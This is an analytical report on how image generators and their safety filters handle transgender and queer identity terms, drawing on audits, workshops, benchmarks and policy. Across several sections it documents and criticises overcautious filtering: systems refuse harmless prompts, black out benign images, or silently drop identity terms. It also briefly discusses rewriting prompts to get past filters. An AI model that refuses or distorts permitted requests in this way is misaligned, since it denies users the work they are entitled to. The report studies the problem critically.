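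The two peaks could also be due to the vague description of the warning. Some people might have imagined a notice about a faulty generator and found it tolerable, while others imagined a notice about trans people and hated it.

### Would a better warning escape the objection?

The survey didn't test a warning triggered by the picture's content, or one that attributed the problem to the generator. The notice that terms had been ignored mentioned misrepresentation, but it was paired with term suppression, so its low rating is weak evidence of what respondents thought of the wording.

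A warning triggered by nudity would avoid the central complaint, because it would apply to a naked cisgender man but not to a clothed trans woman. It still wouldn't be evenly distributed. Stable Diffusion's safety check in 2022 responded to the finished picture, and sometimes blocked one image from a prompt while allowing the other three. Because it flagged "transgender" more than any other identity, a warning based on the same check would have appeared most often on those pictures, and people could still have learned to associate trans people with the warning. An accurate nudity warning would at least be true of the picture it appeared on, but it would miss clothed stereotypes, such as the bearded trans women that DALL·E 2 repeatedly generated.

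A warning that blames the generator would deal with those problems. "This generator often gets transgender people wrong, and this picture may show a stereotype" correctly places the fault and tells the user what to look for. But if the notice appears only for certain identities, their pictures still carry a caveat that other people's don't, and a hurried reader may notice only that trans people have set off another warning. The developer could reduce this problem by applying the same test to every kind of prompt, so that a notice also appears for "nurse" or "chief executive" when the generator stereotypes them. The warning would then be a less easy fix, because the developer would have to measure the generator's errors regularly.

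## Safety filters that suppress the same terms without an explicit rule

An image generation service can block pictures of trans people even if the company never decided to filter gender terms. Commercial image generators filter sexual and hateful material, and these filters sometimes reject a harmless prompt because it contains an identity term. Rejecting harmless content is called over-blocking or over-refusal. It is harder to challenge than an explicit rule because the company can truthfully say it has no policy against the word.

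### How a filter for sex or hate comes to block an identity term

The crudest filters are lists of words banned from prompts, like those Midjourney has used. Someone compiling a list of slurs might well include "queer", and someone compiling pornographic search terms might include "trans". The filter would then block "a queer wedding" just as it would block an insult.

A text classifier can suppress identity terms that nobody has put on a blocklist. It learns from examples that people have labelled acceptable or unacceptable, then scores new text, and the service blocks text that scores above a threshold. If most of the examples containing "gay" are abusive, the word will raise the score. *Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati et al., 2025) reports that in HateXplain, a public research collection of short texts, 85% of sentences containing neutral words for marginalised groups were labelled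 as hate speech. A classifier could flag all of those sentences based on the identity word alone and be right 85% of the time. It would then be wrong about almost every ordinary image prompt containing the word, such as a request for a picture of a gay couple eating breakfast.

Ungless and colleagues suggested, when explaining the nude pictures, that "transgender" often accompanies pornography online. If so, a classifier trained to detect pornographic requests may likewise learn to treat the word as a sign of one. Companies rarely publish the data behind their filters, so outsiders can't check how skewed it is.

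A check on the finished picture may know nothing about the prompt, but it can still block some identities more often than others. One possible reason is that the people who labelled its training pictures considered some bodies more obscene than others. Another is that the generator really does draw more nudity for some words. Suppose that a share g of the pictures for a prompt show nudity, and that the check catches a share t of those and wrongly blocks a share f of the rest. It will block

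g × t + (1 − g) × f

of the pictures. If t is 90% and f is 1%, the check blocks about 12% of pictures for a word with a nudity rate of 12%, and about 3% for a word with a nudity rate of 2%. It treats every picture by the same standard, yet one group sees four times as many blocked pictures. The user may not care whether the generator or the check is at fault, but a developer has to know which one to fix.

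Developers can also filter a generator's training data before they train it. *Un-Straightening Generative AI* cites work by Jesse Dodge and colleagues, which found that the filter for a dataset often used to train generative AI had removed a disproportionate share of documents that discussed LGBTQ+ identities. If developers filtered an image generator's captions in a similar way, it would have fewer ordinary examples of trans people to learn from, and users would get worse pictures rather than refusals.

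### Refusal and term suppression

Most of these filters refuse a request, so the user at least knows it failed, whereas term suppression hides the failure by returning a picture of someone else.

Refusing a prompt can have the same effect as a rule that deletes the term. If a service refuses "trans woman on a beach" but accepts "woman on a beach", a user may delete "trans" and get the picture that a deletion rule would have produced. If this happens regularly, people may stop typing the word, and the company will record fewer refusals.

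### Black squares and blocked prompts in 2022

Ungless and colleagues encountered filters at two stages while generating pictures for their 2023 study. One was in Stable Diffusion 1.5, which checked its finished pictures and replaced any it classified as "NSFW" (not safe for work) with a warning and a black square. This happened when the team asked for a transgender man at a corporate event, for a vector drawing of a latinx person against plain white, and even for just "A woman", but "transgender" was the identity most commonly affected. That finding is a qualitative observation and doesn't include a rate.

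Ungless and colleagues concluded that the text of the prompt wasn't the trigger, because the same prompt could produce three pictures and one black square. The man at the corporate event may have been naked, in which case the filter worked and the generator had failed, or he may have been wearing a suit, in which case the filter blocked a harmless image. Some of the squares probably did hide nudity, because the generator produced plenty that the filter missed. Either way, someone who had typed an innocent prompt received a warning about indecency.

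DALL·E 2 refused some prompts built from the template about a smiling person stroking a dog on a couch. When the person was "cisgender", "trans" or "transgender", the service sometimes replied that the prompt "may contain text that is not allowed by our safety system". It accepted the same sentence with a plain "man", "woman" or "person". The researchers believe the combination of "stroking" and a word for trans status set off the filter, though the service allowed some of these combinations.

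The refusals for "cisgender" suggest that the filter wasn't designed to keep trans people out of pictures, since such a filter would have no reason to reject that word. It more likely associated this whole vocabulary with sex, perhaps partly because "cisgender" and "transgender" can share the token "gender". Rejecting both words still affects trans people more. Because the generator draws cisgender women by default, a cisgender woman can drop "cisgender" from her prompt and lose nothing, but a trans woman who drops "transgender" no longer gets a picture of a trans woman.

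Ungless and colleagues conclude that these safety features probably contribute to erasure and often fail to prevent harmful pictures. The pornography that got through clearly supports the second conclusion. How much the features contributed to erasure depends on how often they blocked harmless requests, which nobody knows for the generators of 2022.

### Thirteen artists and 401 rejected prompts

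*Un-Straightening Generative AI* provides the fullest record of how an image filter handled queer users' prompts. Jordan Taylor and colleagues gave 13 queer artists in the United States access to DALL·E 3 and the language model GPT-4 for five weeks. They set up the models in February 2024 through Microsoft's Azure cloud service. Each week they ran the same online workshop twice, and each artist attended one session. Before most sessions, the artists made slides about their experiences with the models or the alternatives they wanted.

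The researchers' website logged every DALL·E 3 prompt and whether it led to a picture or a moderation error. The system rejected 401 of the artists' 2,092 attempts, or 19%. Ordinary users would probably see a much lower rate, because most of the artists were mainly interested in auditing the models or trying to break them, and one makes homoerotic art. One participant made 713 of the attempts, about a third.

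Many of their complaints were about bodies. One artist asked for a female sphinx in the style of the Symbolist painter Gustave Moreau and blamed the refusals on a check for bare breasts. Another, a crochet artist who used DALL·E 3 for reference pictures, met more "pushback" whenever a scene included women. A week before the artist who requested "intimacy" 24 times presented his attempts, he had asked the group, "How is a queer perspective Not Safe For Work?" Five of his 24 requests were refused, and none produced a same-sex couple.

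The team then looked for words that predicted a refusal. It used logistic regression, which estimates the probability p that the system will reject a prompt from the words in it:

log(p / (1 − p)) = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …

Each x stands for one word in the prompt, and its weight b indicates how strongly that word pushes the estimate towards refusal. The researchers excluded words that occurred in fewer than three prompts, which left 2,088 words, and used a standard penalty to keep the weights small.

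The 40 words most strongly associated with rejection included "lgbtqia", "multigender" and "female", while "male" was among the 40 most strongly associated with acceptance. Many of the other words associated with rejection are what one would expect from a filter for sex and violence, such as "erotic", "fetish" and "corpses". Several were critical of the police.

But the list also contains "banana", "knight", "condensed" and "milk", which OpenAI presumably didn't mean to suppress. These words probably came from particular artists' projects and were listed because something else in the same prompts triggered the filter. "Lgbtqia" and "multigender" could have got onto the list in the same way.

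The data are also sparse for a model of this size. There were almost as many words as attempts, and the attempts included only 918 different prompts because the artists used 325 of them more than once. The researchers kept the repeats because the system didn't always make the same decision about the same text. A word could therefore qualify because of one prompt that somebody sent three times. Even if every attempt were independent, a word with no effect that appeared in three attempts would have about a 0.7% chance (0.19³) of all three being refused. Among 500 such words, three or four would look as though the filter always blocked them.

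The researchers offer the analysis as supporting evidence for what the artists had noticed, which seems about right, and warn against treating it as a comprehensive audit of DALL·E 3's moderation. Neither list of 40 includes "transgender", "nonbinary" or "queer". Two of the artists got plenty of pictures from the prompt "a queer person", so the system evidently didn't routinely reject "queer".

### Audits of text moderation services

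Larger studies have tested commercial text-moderation classifiers. These studies don't involve images, but checking prompts for an image service is a similar task.

In 2024, Hartmann and colleagues sent about five million queries to services from Amazon, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Jigsaw, which Google's parent company owns. In one experiment, they replaced only the term for a dominant group in a sentence with one for a marginalised group and compared the hate scores. The strongest bias was against terms for LGBTQIA+ people, and it appeared in every service. On a scale from 0 to 1, scores rose by an average of 0.24 for "gay" and 0.05 for the broader LGBTQ+ label. An increase of 0.24 could easily push a harmless sentence over a threshold of 0.5. Because the two averages differ so much, a result for "gay" may not apply to "transgender".

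The same services often missed hate speech that didn't name its target. Jigsaw's Perspective, for example, missed 75% of the hateful statements in a dataset of mostly indirect hate speech. A filter that relies on identity words can therefore block a trans person's harmless sentence and let through an indirect insult about trans people.

Proebsting, Anigboro and colleagues (2025), in *Identity-related Speech Suppression in Generative AI Content Moderation*, looked only at wrongly flagged text. They tested five services on more than half a million items and calculated

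speech suppression = (false-flag rate for the group's content) / (false-flag rate for all content).

A value of 1 means a service wrongly flags content about the group as often as content in general, and a value of 2 means it does so twice as often. For services that return scores rather than yes-or-no flags, the researchers compared median scores. The table gives their results for LGBT content.

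| Service | Online comments and posts | Plot summaries and other longer text | Short template phrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google (scores) | 0.70 | 1.23 | 1.16 |
| Jigsaw Perspective (scores) | 1.58 | 0.93 | 3.60 |
| OpenAI (flags) | 1.35 | 1.64 | 3.59 |
| Llama Guard (flags) | 1.42 | 0.98 | 0.89 |
| Anthropic (flags) | 0.92 | 1.32 | 0.70 |

The results vary too much to be summarized as "moderation services over-block LGBT content." Google's service gave LGBT comments lower scores than comments in general, while Jigsaw's gave them higher ones. OpenAI's service was the only one above 1 in all three columns when judged by its flags. Its median scores for LGBT content were below average in the first two columns, so it must have given most of this content low scores and flagged a minority.

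The template phrases best isolate the effect of the identity terms, because phrases such as "hug gay" put different terms in the same slot and leave little else for a classifier to react to. OpenAI had used similar templates in training to break the link between identity words and abuse. That brought its false flags close to zero for most groups, but the ratio was still 3.59 for LGBT terms and 1.83 for straight ones. In the wider data, both groups' content also tended to be flagged as sexual. The service may treat any mention of sexual orientation as a hint of sex, which would affect LGBT people more but not exclusively.

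For plot summaries and other longer text, OpenAI's ratio was higher for straight content, at 1.98. That comparison isn't very fair, because the researchers identified straight films using a Wikipedia category of American romantic comedies, whose plots may contain more sex than the average film's.

Ratios can also make a small problem look large. OpenAI's service wrongly flagged only about 3% of the longer text overall, so a ratio of 1.64 means that it flagged roughly 5% of the harmless LGBT content. For comments and posts, it wrongly flagged about 20% overall and 27% of the harmless LGBT content. Users would be annoyed if a service refused 5% of their prompts, and would find it close to unusable if it refused 27%.

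Neither audit gives a separate overall rate for gender identity. Both group trans people with lesbian, gay and bisexual people. An image service might also set a different threshold or use a different classifier.

### Filters that react to wording in image prompts

*Not Safe for All* (Kim, Choi and Kim, 2026) audited filters on image prompts, though it examined dialect, not gender. The researchers used a language model to translate thousands of prompts from standard American English into five other varieties of English. The meaning stayed the same, so a filter that responds to meaning should have produced the same result for each version.

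One open-source filter flagged 16% of the harmless prompts in standard English, 32% in African American English and 44% in Chicano English. The toxicity score of a prompt for a black-and-white photograph of an unmade bed with a laptop on it rose from 0.07 to 0.69 when the researchers rewrote the prompt in African American English. Random typos that changed the text by a similar amount didn't have this effect, so the filter wasn't just reacting to unusual spelling. Indian English made almost no difference, and Jamaican English made false flags less common.

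Kim and colleagues traced the problem to training data. When they trained a filter on standard English alone, its false-flag rate for the other dialects differed from the standard rate by an average of 11 percentage points. When they trained it on equal amounts of each dialect, the gap disappeared. This is encouraging for identity terms, since a filter could similarly be trained on many harmless prompts that contain "transgender". But the problems differ because the dialects were rare in the training data, whereas "transgender" may be common there but appear mostly in harmful prompts.

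The audit also shows that a filter can let nearly all harmless prompts through. OpenAI's moderation service wrongly flagged only about 0.2% of them in any dialect, but it also caught only 30% of the harmful prompts in standard English.

PromptGuard, another tool in the audit, adds a learned safety signal to the encoded prompt instead of refusing it. The signal is meant to make the generator produce a milder image. With harmless prompts, the image departed markedly from the request about 20% of the time in standard English and about 50% of the time in Chicano English. The researchers measured this with software that estimates how well an image matches a text, and they acknowledge that a change in style or layout can also lower the match.

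PromptGuard is closer to term suppression than a refusal is, because the user gets a picture of something else with no explanation. If a tool like this reacted to "transgender", it might make the person in the picture look cisgender, and there would be no explicit rule to blame for the change. But Kim and colleagues didn't test any gender terms, and they ran PromptGuard on Stable Diffusion 1.4, a generator from 2022.

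### How often image services refuse harmless prompts

*OVERT* is a benchmark that tests whether entire image services refuse harmless prompts. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2025) used language models to write its 4,600 prompts, which look dangerous but aren't, such as a request for a tutorial on destroying infrastructure with fireworks in the game Minecraft. They counted a missing or completely masked picture as a refusal, so Stable Diffusion's black squares would qualify.

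The team tested Imagen 3, DALL·E 3, FLUX1.1 Pro and Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large on a sample of 1,800 prompts. Stable Diffusion refused almost none, while the other three refused a significant share. Services that were better at avoiding harmful pictures also tended to refuse more harmless prompts, with a rank correlation of about 0.9. So a developer who uses a stricter filter to block degrading pictures of trans people can't assume it will still allow harmless ones.

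Refusal rates depended heavily on how people reached a model. DALL·E 3 refused 7.5% of harmless prompts that touched on individuals' privacy when the researchers used its programming interface, and 88% when they used a web page based on ChatGPT. The artists used DALL·E 3 through Azure, and they might have seen quite different refusals if they had typed the same words into ChatGPT.

The researchers deliberately kept difficult prompts that another model was inclined to refuse, so these percentages don't describe everyday use. The test's nine categories include sexual content and discrimination but not gender identity, and an average for "discrimination" wouldn't show what happens to a prompt such as "nonbinary person at a wedding".

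Cheng and colleagues also tried rewriting prompts to avoid refusals. This worked to some extent, but it often changed what the prompt meant, which would make it a poor solution for identity terms. A rewriter could get "trans woman stroking her dog" past an oversensitive filter by removing "trans". The service would then refuse fewer prompts, but it would do so by suppressing the term.

### Who decides what is explicit

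Measuring over-blocking requires someone to decide which refusals were mistakes. If a filter blocks a picture of a shirtless trans man at a swimming pool, a researcher has to decide whether the picture is harmless before counting the refusal as over-blocking. Many people would accept the same picture of a cisgender man without hesitation.

*Queering the Audits* (Pranav, Valentine and colleagues, 2026) is the organisers' account of a workshop that Queer in AI held at EurIPS 2025, a machine-learning conference. Sixteen queer participants examined four types of AI system, and four participants discussed a model that removes "sexually explicit" images from social media. They considered defining the problem the most consequential stage, and asked who had defined "sexually explicit" and by whose norms. They worried that such models associate queerness with sexual deviancy and flag queer bodies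 regardless of context. They also argued that without published criteria, people can't tell what triggered a removal and may start to censor themselves.

Another group discussed how a model will learn to treat queer bodies as more obscene than other bodies if the workers who label its training data see them that way. That bias would be in the filter itself, unlike the earlier example, in which the generator produced more nudity.

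The workshop groups had 30 minutes to analyse descriptions of systems and didn't test any products. All the participants had technical backgrounds in AI or worked on AI policy. Social media moderation also differs from image generation, because a platform removes a picture of a real person that someone chose to post. Still, the question about definitions applies directly to the black squares of 2022. A filter that had learned to classify a trans man's bare chest as a woman's might block an image of him in swimming trunks, and a researcher who used the same definition would record that decision as correct.

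### What is known about current generators

OpenAI's 2026 image products still check both the request and the finished picture, but they may no longer block identity terms. Developers have had four years to improve the filters, and a language model that reads the whole prompt should handle "stroking her dog" better than DALL·E 2 did. QueerAF's report that AI systems had begun to block "queer" is weak evidence that such blocking continues.

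As of December 2026, no published study appears to have measured over-blocking of gender terms on the generators most people now use. The artists worked with DALL·E 3, the OVERT team tested products that now have successors, and the dialect audit couldn't include commercial generators because their safety systems are proprietary. The refusal rate for "transgender woman at a corporate event" might now be zero or several times the rate for "woman at a corporate event".

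Finding out wouldn't take a large project. A researcher could send matched prompts with and without the identity word and count the refusals. To have about an 80% chance of detecting a difference d between two refusal rates with an average of p, the usual rule of thumb requires roughly

16 × p × (1 − p) / d²

attempts with each version. If the true rates were 2% and 6%, that comes to 384 attempts each. The researcher would want to spread them over many different scenes, since repeating one prompt mostly measures the filter's reaction to that prompt. Someone would also have to look at the pictures that came back, because a service that had quietly dropped "transgender" would have a perfect record on refusals.

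## The case for filtering anyway

No company appears to have publicly defended a rule that suppresses gender-identity terms in an image generator, so the best case for one has to come from the arguments developers have made for other filters and from the commercial and political pressure they face.

### A stopgap while the generator improves

Retraining a generator is slow, but an engineer can add a word to a blocklist in minutes. Until a retrained generator is ready, a developer who does nothing keeps supplying pictures they know are degrading. It is fairer to compare a filter with the current generator than with a better one that users can't have yet. A few respondents to the 2023 survey by Ungless and colleagues accepted filters as a temporary measure.

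The image-generation company Midjourney made the same argument in 2023 after banning words such as "placenta", "cervix" and "fallopian tubes" from prompts. Its founder, David Holz, called the bans a temporary measure to stop violent or sexualised pictures while the company "improves things on the AI side", according to PetaPixel's *Midjourney Bans Words About the Reproductive System to Fight AI Porn*. Moderators tracked how people used particular words and periodically changed the list.

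The bans also stopped harmless requests. The Intercept (2023) reported that Midjourney rejected a prompt from Julia Rockwell, a clinical data analyst who wanted a fun picture of a placenta for a friend who studies the organ. Seven of the nine banned words that PetaPixel lists concern female anatomy or pregnancy. Marzyeh Ghassemi, a researcher at the MIT Jameel Clinic, thought the approach was misguided and warned that it might worsen existing inequalities, according to Community Jameel's *AI image generator Midjourney blocks porn by banning words*. A ban on "transgender" would be harder to defend than a ban on "vulva", because "vulva" at least names something a pornographic picture might show.

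Midjourney's guidelines do not show whether the temporary bans ended. In April 2023, when The Intercept found that Midjourney was also rejecting "abortion", the company's guidelines page listed the banned words. By June 2026, its *Community Guidelines* had no such list and stated only that the service blocks some inputs automatically, so a user has to try "placenta" to find out whether it is blocked.

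In March 2024, Midjourney took another temporary measure, blocking pictures of Joe Biden and Donald Trump. Holz told users it was time to "put some foots down on election-related stuff for a bit" (PBS, 2024). That block was tied to an election with a known date, whereas a filter meant to last until "the AI side" improves has no set end date, and someone has to decide what counts as improvement.

The length of the stopgap can decide whether it was worth having. Suppose a filter does an amount of good, B, in each month before the generator improves, and an amount of harm, C, in each month it stays on afterwards. If the improvement takes R months and the filter stays on for L months, adding it is worthwhile only if

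B × R > C × (L − R).

If B and C are equal and the improvement takes six months, a filter that stays on for more than a year does more harm than good. Many respondents would deny that B is positive. But even a developer who is sure that B is positive can't justify the filter without some idea of L.

A developer who seriously meant the filter to be temporary could set a date on which it expires unless someone makes a new case for it. They would also need to test the generator privately with the filter off, using a comparison such as the one Ungless and colleagues made in 2023. They could remove the filter once "transgender woman" produced nudity no more often than "woman", within a margin fixed in advance. Without a date or a test, the filter is likely to stay, because the engineers who could remove it have other work.

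### Deliberate abuse

Survey respondents often worried about deliberate abuse, such as transphobic pictures and propaganda. Ungless and colleagues shared this worry and released their own pictures only on request, partly because people could post them with transphobic messages or use them to train software that identifies trans people. A defender of filtering can fairly argue that it is harder to mock a group with a generator that ignores the group's name.

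But friendly users type identity terms too, and probably more reliably than hostile users, who can instead type a slur or describe a man in a dress. Suppose that 1,000 prompts are meant to depict trans people, that 5% of them are hostile, and that identity terms appear in half of the hostile prompts and 90% of the friendly ones. These figures are invented because nobody has published real ones.

| | Prompts | Caught by a filter on the term | Missed |
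|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile | 50 | 25 | 25 |
| Friendly | 950 | 855 | 95 |

The filter would catch about 34 friendly prompts for every hostile one and still miss half the abuse. Even if half of 1,000 prompts were hostile, it would catch 450 friendly ones and 250 hostile ones. It would catch more hostile prompts than friendly ones only where abuse is very common or abusers can't avoid using the word.

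One abuse that respondents feared, training software to recognise trans people, nearly depends on prompts that contain the word "transgender". The training requires thousands of labelled pictures, and typing the word is the easiest way to get the label. A filter would hinder anyone attempting this, but they could instead run an open generator such as Stable Diffusion on their own computer. A limit on bulk use would also hinder them, without affecting someone who wants a single portrait. Midjourney already prohibits automated use of its service, whatever the prompt.

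Deleting the term is less effective against propaganda than it seems. The filter would change "transgender people attacking a church" to "people attacking a church", and the user could then add a caption calling the people transgender.

A rule about content fits the problem better than a filter on words. Midjourney forbids content that people could view as "racist, homophobic, disturbing, or in some way derogatory to a community". A moderator could apply that rule to a cruel picture of a trans woman, whatever words produced it, and leave alone a picture of her stroking her dog. This takes judgement, and moderation software often makes mistakes, especially when an insult is indirect. A check at the point of generation also can't stop somebody from posting a pleasant portrait with a hateful message.

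### What happened to Gemini

A company might also suppress the subject to protect itself. In early February 2024, Google let users of its Gemini chatbot generate pictures of people. It suspended the feature about three weeks later, after users complained that it inaccurately depicted historical figures as people of colour. *Google halts Gemini AI image tool weeks after launch* (Morris, 2024) reported that critics including Elon Musk called the company "woke".

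Prabhakar Raghavan, a senior vice president at Google, explained the failure in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (2024). Google had tuned the product to show a range of people, so that a request for football players wouldn't always produce one ethnicity. The tuning didn't account for prompts where a range made no sense. Over time, the model also became far more cautious than Google had intended and refused some innocuous prompts.

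Google tried to represent more kinds of people and got ridicule and a political row, so an executive at another company could reasonably decide to be cautious. Trans people are at least as contested a subject. A stereotyped picture will offend trans users, a flattering one may anger people who regard it as propaganda, and either can go viral. If the service quietly draws a cisgender woman instead, users have no embarrassing picture to share. Holz seemed to want to avoid similar trouble when he told Midjourney users, "I don't really care about political speech" (quoted by Nover in *Midjourney quiets down politics*).

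This is convincing as a prediction of what companies will do. But Gemini is an odd precedent for suppressing terms, because its best-known pictures were embarrassing for departing from what the user had asked for. Raghavan wrote that someone who asks for "a Black teacher in a classroom" should "absolutely get a response that accurately reflects what you ask for". "Transgender woman at a corporate event" is the same kind of request. Deleting "transgender" would deliberately repeat Google's mistake of departing from the prompt, and rejecting the prompt would repeat its later mistake of refusing requests it should have fulfilled.

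Google's suspension also covered pictures of all people. Raghavan stressed that the company hadn't wanted Gemini to refuse pictures of any particular group. A suspension that annoys nearly every user gives a company a strong reason to fix the product, and Gemini was drawing people again by January 2026, when Balestri tested it. Hiding one group is also risky for a company, since YouTube and Instagram both had to back down after people discovered that they were hiding LGBTQ material.

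### What the US government has asked for

In July 2025, President Trump signed an executive order titled *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. Some companies may take it as a reason to keep trans people out of their products.

The order's opening statement of purpose calls "diversity, equity, and inclusion" (DEI) a destructive ideology. It lists "transgenderism" among the concepts that DEI brings into AI, and objects to "manipulation of racial or sexual representation in model outputs". Its examples include an unnamed model that changed the race or sex of popes, Vikings and America's founders in pictures, and a model's output that said a user shouldn't "misgender" someone even to prevent a nuclear apocalypse.

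The operative part is narrower and limits federal agencies to buying large language models that follow two principles. "Truth-seeking" covers factual accuracy, and "ideological neutrality" means not manipulating answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI". Developers may not intentionally build partisan or ideological judgements into a model's output unless the user prompts those judgements or can readily see them. This part doesn't mention gender or pictures. Even if an official regarded a trans woman in a picture as an ideological statement, a user who typed "transgender woman" would have prompted it. The order more plausibly threatens a generator that adds trans people unprompted.

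The executive order also leaves private sales alone. Trump wrote that the government should be "hesitant to regulate" models in the private marketplace. He went further at the signing and encouraged "all American companies" to join him in rejecting "poisonous Marxism" in technology, as Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025) reported, but this was political pressure without legal force.

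The White House budget office issued its instructions to agencies in December 2025 in Vought's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025). The memo drops the words "such as DEI" from the neutrality principle and doesn't mention gender. It covers image tools only lightly, and agencies buying them should use the guidance "where practicable" when deciding what documents to request. For language models, agencies may ask vendors which types of output their safety filters restrict, so a vendor that suppressed "transgender" might have to disclose the rule. The memo expires in December 2027 unless the office's director decides otherwise, whereas Midjourney's word bans had no default expiry.

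Individual agencies have since written their own terms. The Department of Energy's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026) includes a contract clause that defines neutrality as not favouring or disfavouring any party, ideology or viewpoint by default. The clause doesn't mention gender identity, but it requires contractors to test for "demographic" bias, for instance with pairs of matched prompts. A model that ignored "transgender" but not "cisgender" could well fail such a test.

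The General Services Administration (GSA), which handles purchasing for much of the government, introduced a clause on 19 October 2026, before formal rulemaking. It applies to products in which a language model is a material feature and handles government data, according to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, an alert from the law firm Wiley. The agency removed most references to "unbiased AI principles" after complaints, but it may still check models for "unsolicited ideological content" and suspend their use at any time. Will (2026) quotes the clause in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*. Harper (2026) reported in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* that the Pentagon followed with contract templates, and that the official who issued them called compliance with the White House directives mandatory.

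The order and its guidance remain in force as of December 2026, and none of these documents requires a generator to suppress a gender-identity term. The better argument for filtering is that they are vague, and a vendor who can't tell what an official will object to may decide to avoid depicting trans people altogether. Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, said that "ideological content could mean very different things to different people". Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology thought the final GSA clause was much improved but still left room for an official to pressure a vendor. Both comments appear in Will (2026), *‘Hallelujah’*.

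Resellers have an additional reason to filter. Will (2026) reports in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* that a coalition of contractors told the GSA that companies offering somebody else's model generally can't guarantee its neutrality. Such a company can't retrain the model, but it can put a word filter in front of it. Still, no vendor appears to have said publicly that it filtered gender terms because of the order. Some other countries have restricted portrayals of LGBTQ people by law, as Hungary did in 2021, but no reliable report appears to connect such a law to an image generator's filters.

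### Protecting a group and hiding it

A developer might filter gender-identity terms to spare trans people degrading pictures, or because the developer or a client wants fewer trans people in pictures. The same rule could serve either aim, and a user who asked for a trans woman would get a picture of a cisgender woman in both cases.

If the generator improved, a developer that filters gender-identity terms to protect people from bad depictions would no longer have a reason to keep the rule. A developer that objects to the depictions themselves would have a stronger reason to keep it, because the blocked pictures would now be realistic and appealing. The protective developer also has no reason to hide the rule from users, and should prefer a check that lets good pictures through. An outsider could ask any company that filters these terms what result would persuade it to stop.

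However, a company that has built a list to protect trans people already has the software it would need to hide them. If a new owner or a large customer wanted the list kept for that purpose, nobody would have to change the code, and users would keep getting the same pictures.

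## What affected people asked for instead, and the problems with it

Twenty-two of the 35 people in the 2023 survey suggested how image generators should treat non-cisgender identities. They wanted better training images, ways to edit generated pictures, and a say for their communities in how companies develop the technology. Some also asked for changes that no developer could make, including one person who wrote that a solution "may require uhhh fixing society generally".

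### More and better training images

Respondents rated adding training images 5.3 out of 7 on average, well above any filter. New training images can change what the generator draws, whereas filters leave it as it is. If developers trained it on pictures of trans women at work, on holiday and at home with their dogs, pornography would make up a smaller share of the images it associates with "transgender woman".

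Some respondents warned that extra data could reinforce stereotypes. A developer who collected every web picture captioned "nonbinary", for instance, would get many pictures of Pride marches. Ungless and colleagues quote one respondent who wanted "a diverse and representative set of images". Interviewees also said that some communities have few members or rarely appear in photographs. The researchers think these groups need methods that let a generator learn from less data.

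Many suitable pictures of trans people are probably already online, with captions that don't mention that anyone in them is trans. A developer could make them useful for training a generator by adding "transgender" to the captions, but that would create the labelled collection that some respondents feared. The same captioned pictures could also be used to train a program to recognise trans people.

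A "trans recognition system", the term used in the survey's results, would make many mistakes because many trans people look like anyone else, but it could still be dangerous. Suppose that 1% of people are trans and that a program classifies 95% of both trans and cisgender people correctly, which is surely optimistic. In a crowd of 10,000, it would flag 95 trans people and 495 cisgender people. If someone used it to harass or exclude trans people, most of those harmed would be cisgender, but the 95 trans people would be in no less danger.

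Leaks are another risk, since the labelled photographs could out the people in them. Someone who agrees to the label at 20 may not want it at 30, and deleting their photograph from the collection doesn't remove what a trained generator has already learned from it.

Ungless and colleagues suggest that community members lead the curation and help to write sensitive labels. A developer could also pay people to pose for pictures and keep the collection private, though pictures of a few hundred people would show a narrower range than the web does. The interviewees also asked for openness about where training material comes from. A developer can keep the pictures private and still publish how it found people, what they agreed to and what it paid them.

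### Control by the user

Some respondents wanted users to be able to edit a picture's gender presentation after generation. A user who got a picture of a bearded trans woman at a corporate event could ask for a clean-shaven one, while another user could keep the beard. Nobody would have to decide what a trans woman should look like or compile a labelled collection of images. Such tools were only emerging when the researchers wrote up the survey, which mentions OpenAI's then-new Outpainting feature for extending a picture beyond its edges. Users of chat-based generators can now ask for changes in ordinary language.

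Other studies report similar suggestions. In a 2025 study of language models by Ungless and colleagues, a trans or non-binary expert said that an imaginary character's appearance should be "interactionally negotiated" with the user, rather than defaulting to thin, white and androgynous. Participants in *Bias, Accuracy, and Trust* suggested that ChatGPT ask clarifying questions. An image service could do the same, but asking only when users type "transgender" would give trans users an extra step that others don't face. It would be fairer to ask whenever a prompt leaves the person's appearance open.

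Editing leaves users to correct the images themselves. Someone who wants a non-binary office worker without a rainbow pin has to remove it from every image, and other users will still get it. The service's safety filters may well block some edits, such as a request to change somebody's chest. Abusers can edit pictures too, as the 2023 study acknowledges. They could use the same tool that removes a beard to add one and mock somebody.

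Opt-in moderation would give users a different kind of control, because a filter would stay off until they turned it on. In *Un-Straightening Generative AI*, the artist who kept asking DALL·E 3 for "intimacy" made a slide that lays the results over a photograph of two men kissing at a protest, with a gap for each refusal. The slide shows why opt-in moderation might appeal to people. The artist had asked for pictures of intimacy, so the refusals didn't protect them from anything they wanted to avoid.

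Opt-in moderation suits filters that protect the person looking at the picture, such as a nudity filter that users can turn on if they want it. It doesn't suit filters that protect other people, because somebody making transphobic propaganda would never opt in. Services would need to separate the two kinds, but requests that mention trans people are hard to divide this way. Ungless and colleagues searched a large public set of chatbot conversations for prompts with trans-related terms and estimated, with a rough automatic method, that about 20% were malicious or sexually explicit. That figure groups malicious prompts with explicit ones, though a trans adult who writes erotica about trans characters may be doing nothing wrong.

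A nudity filter that users can switch on or off also doesn't help a trans woman who wants an office portrait. A poor generator may show her nude when the filter is off, and turning it on may just block the picture.

### Community involvement and harm bounties

Interviewee D wanted community input "at every step". Interviewee A suggested that a community give feedback on what it feels is "right for them". Two survey respondents wanted non-cisgender people to take part in reinforcement learning, where people rate a model's output and the developer adjusts the model to produce more of what they rate highly. Ungless and colleagues also recommend diverse hiring and paid consultancy.

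All of this depends on whom a company asks and whether it listens. Some of the filters in the 2023 survey came from casual conversations with colleagues and community members, and respondents still disliked them. A developer who consulted two trans employees could easily make the same mistake. A manager who wants to release the product on time can also overrule those employees.

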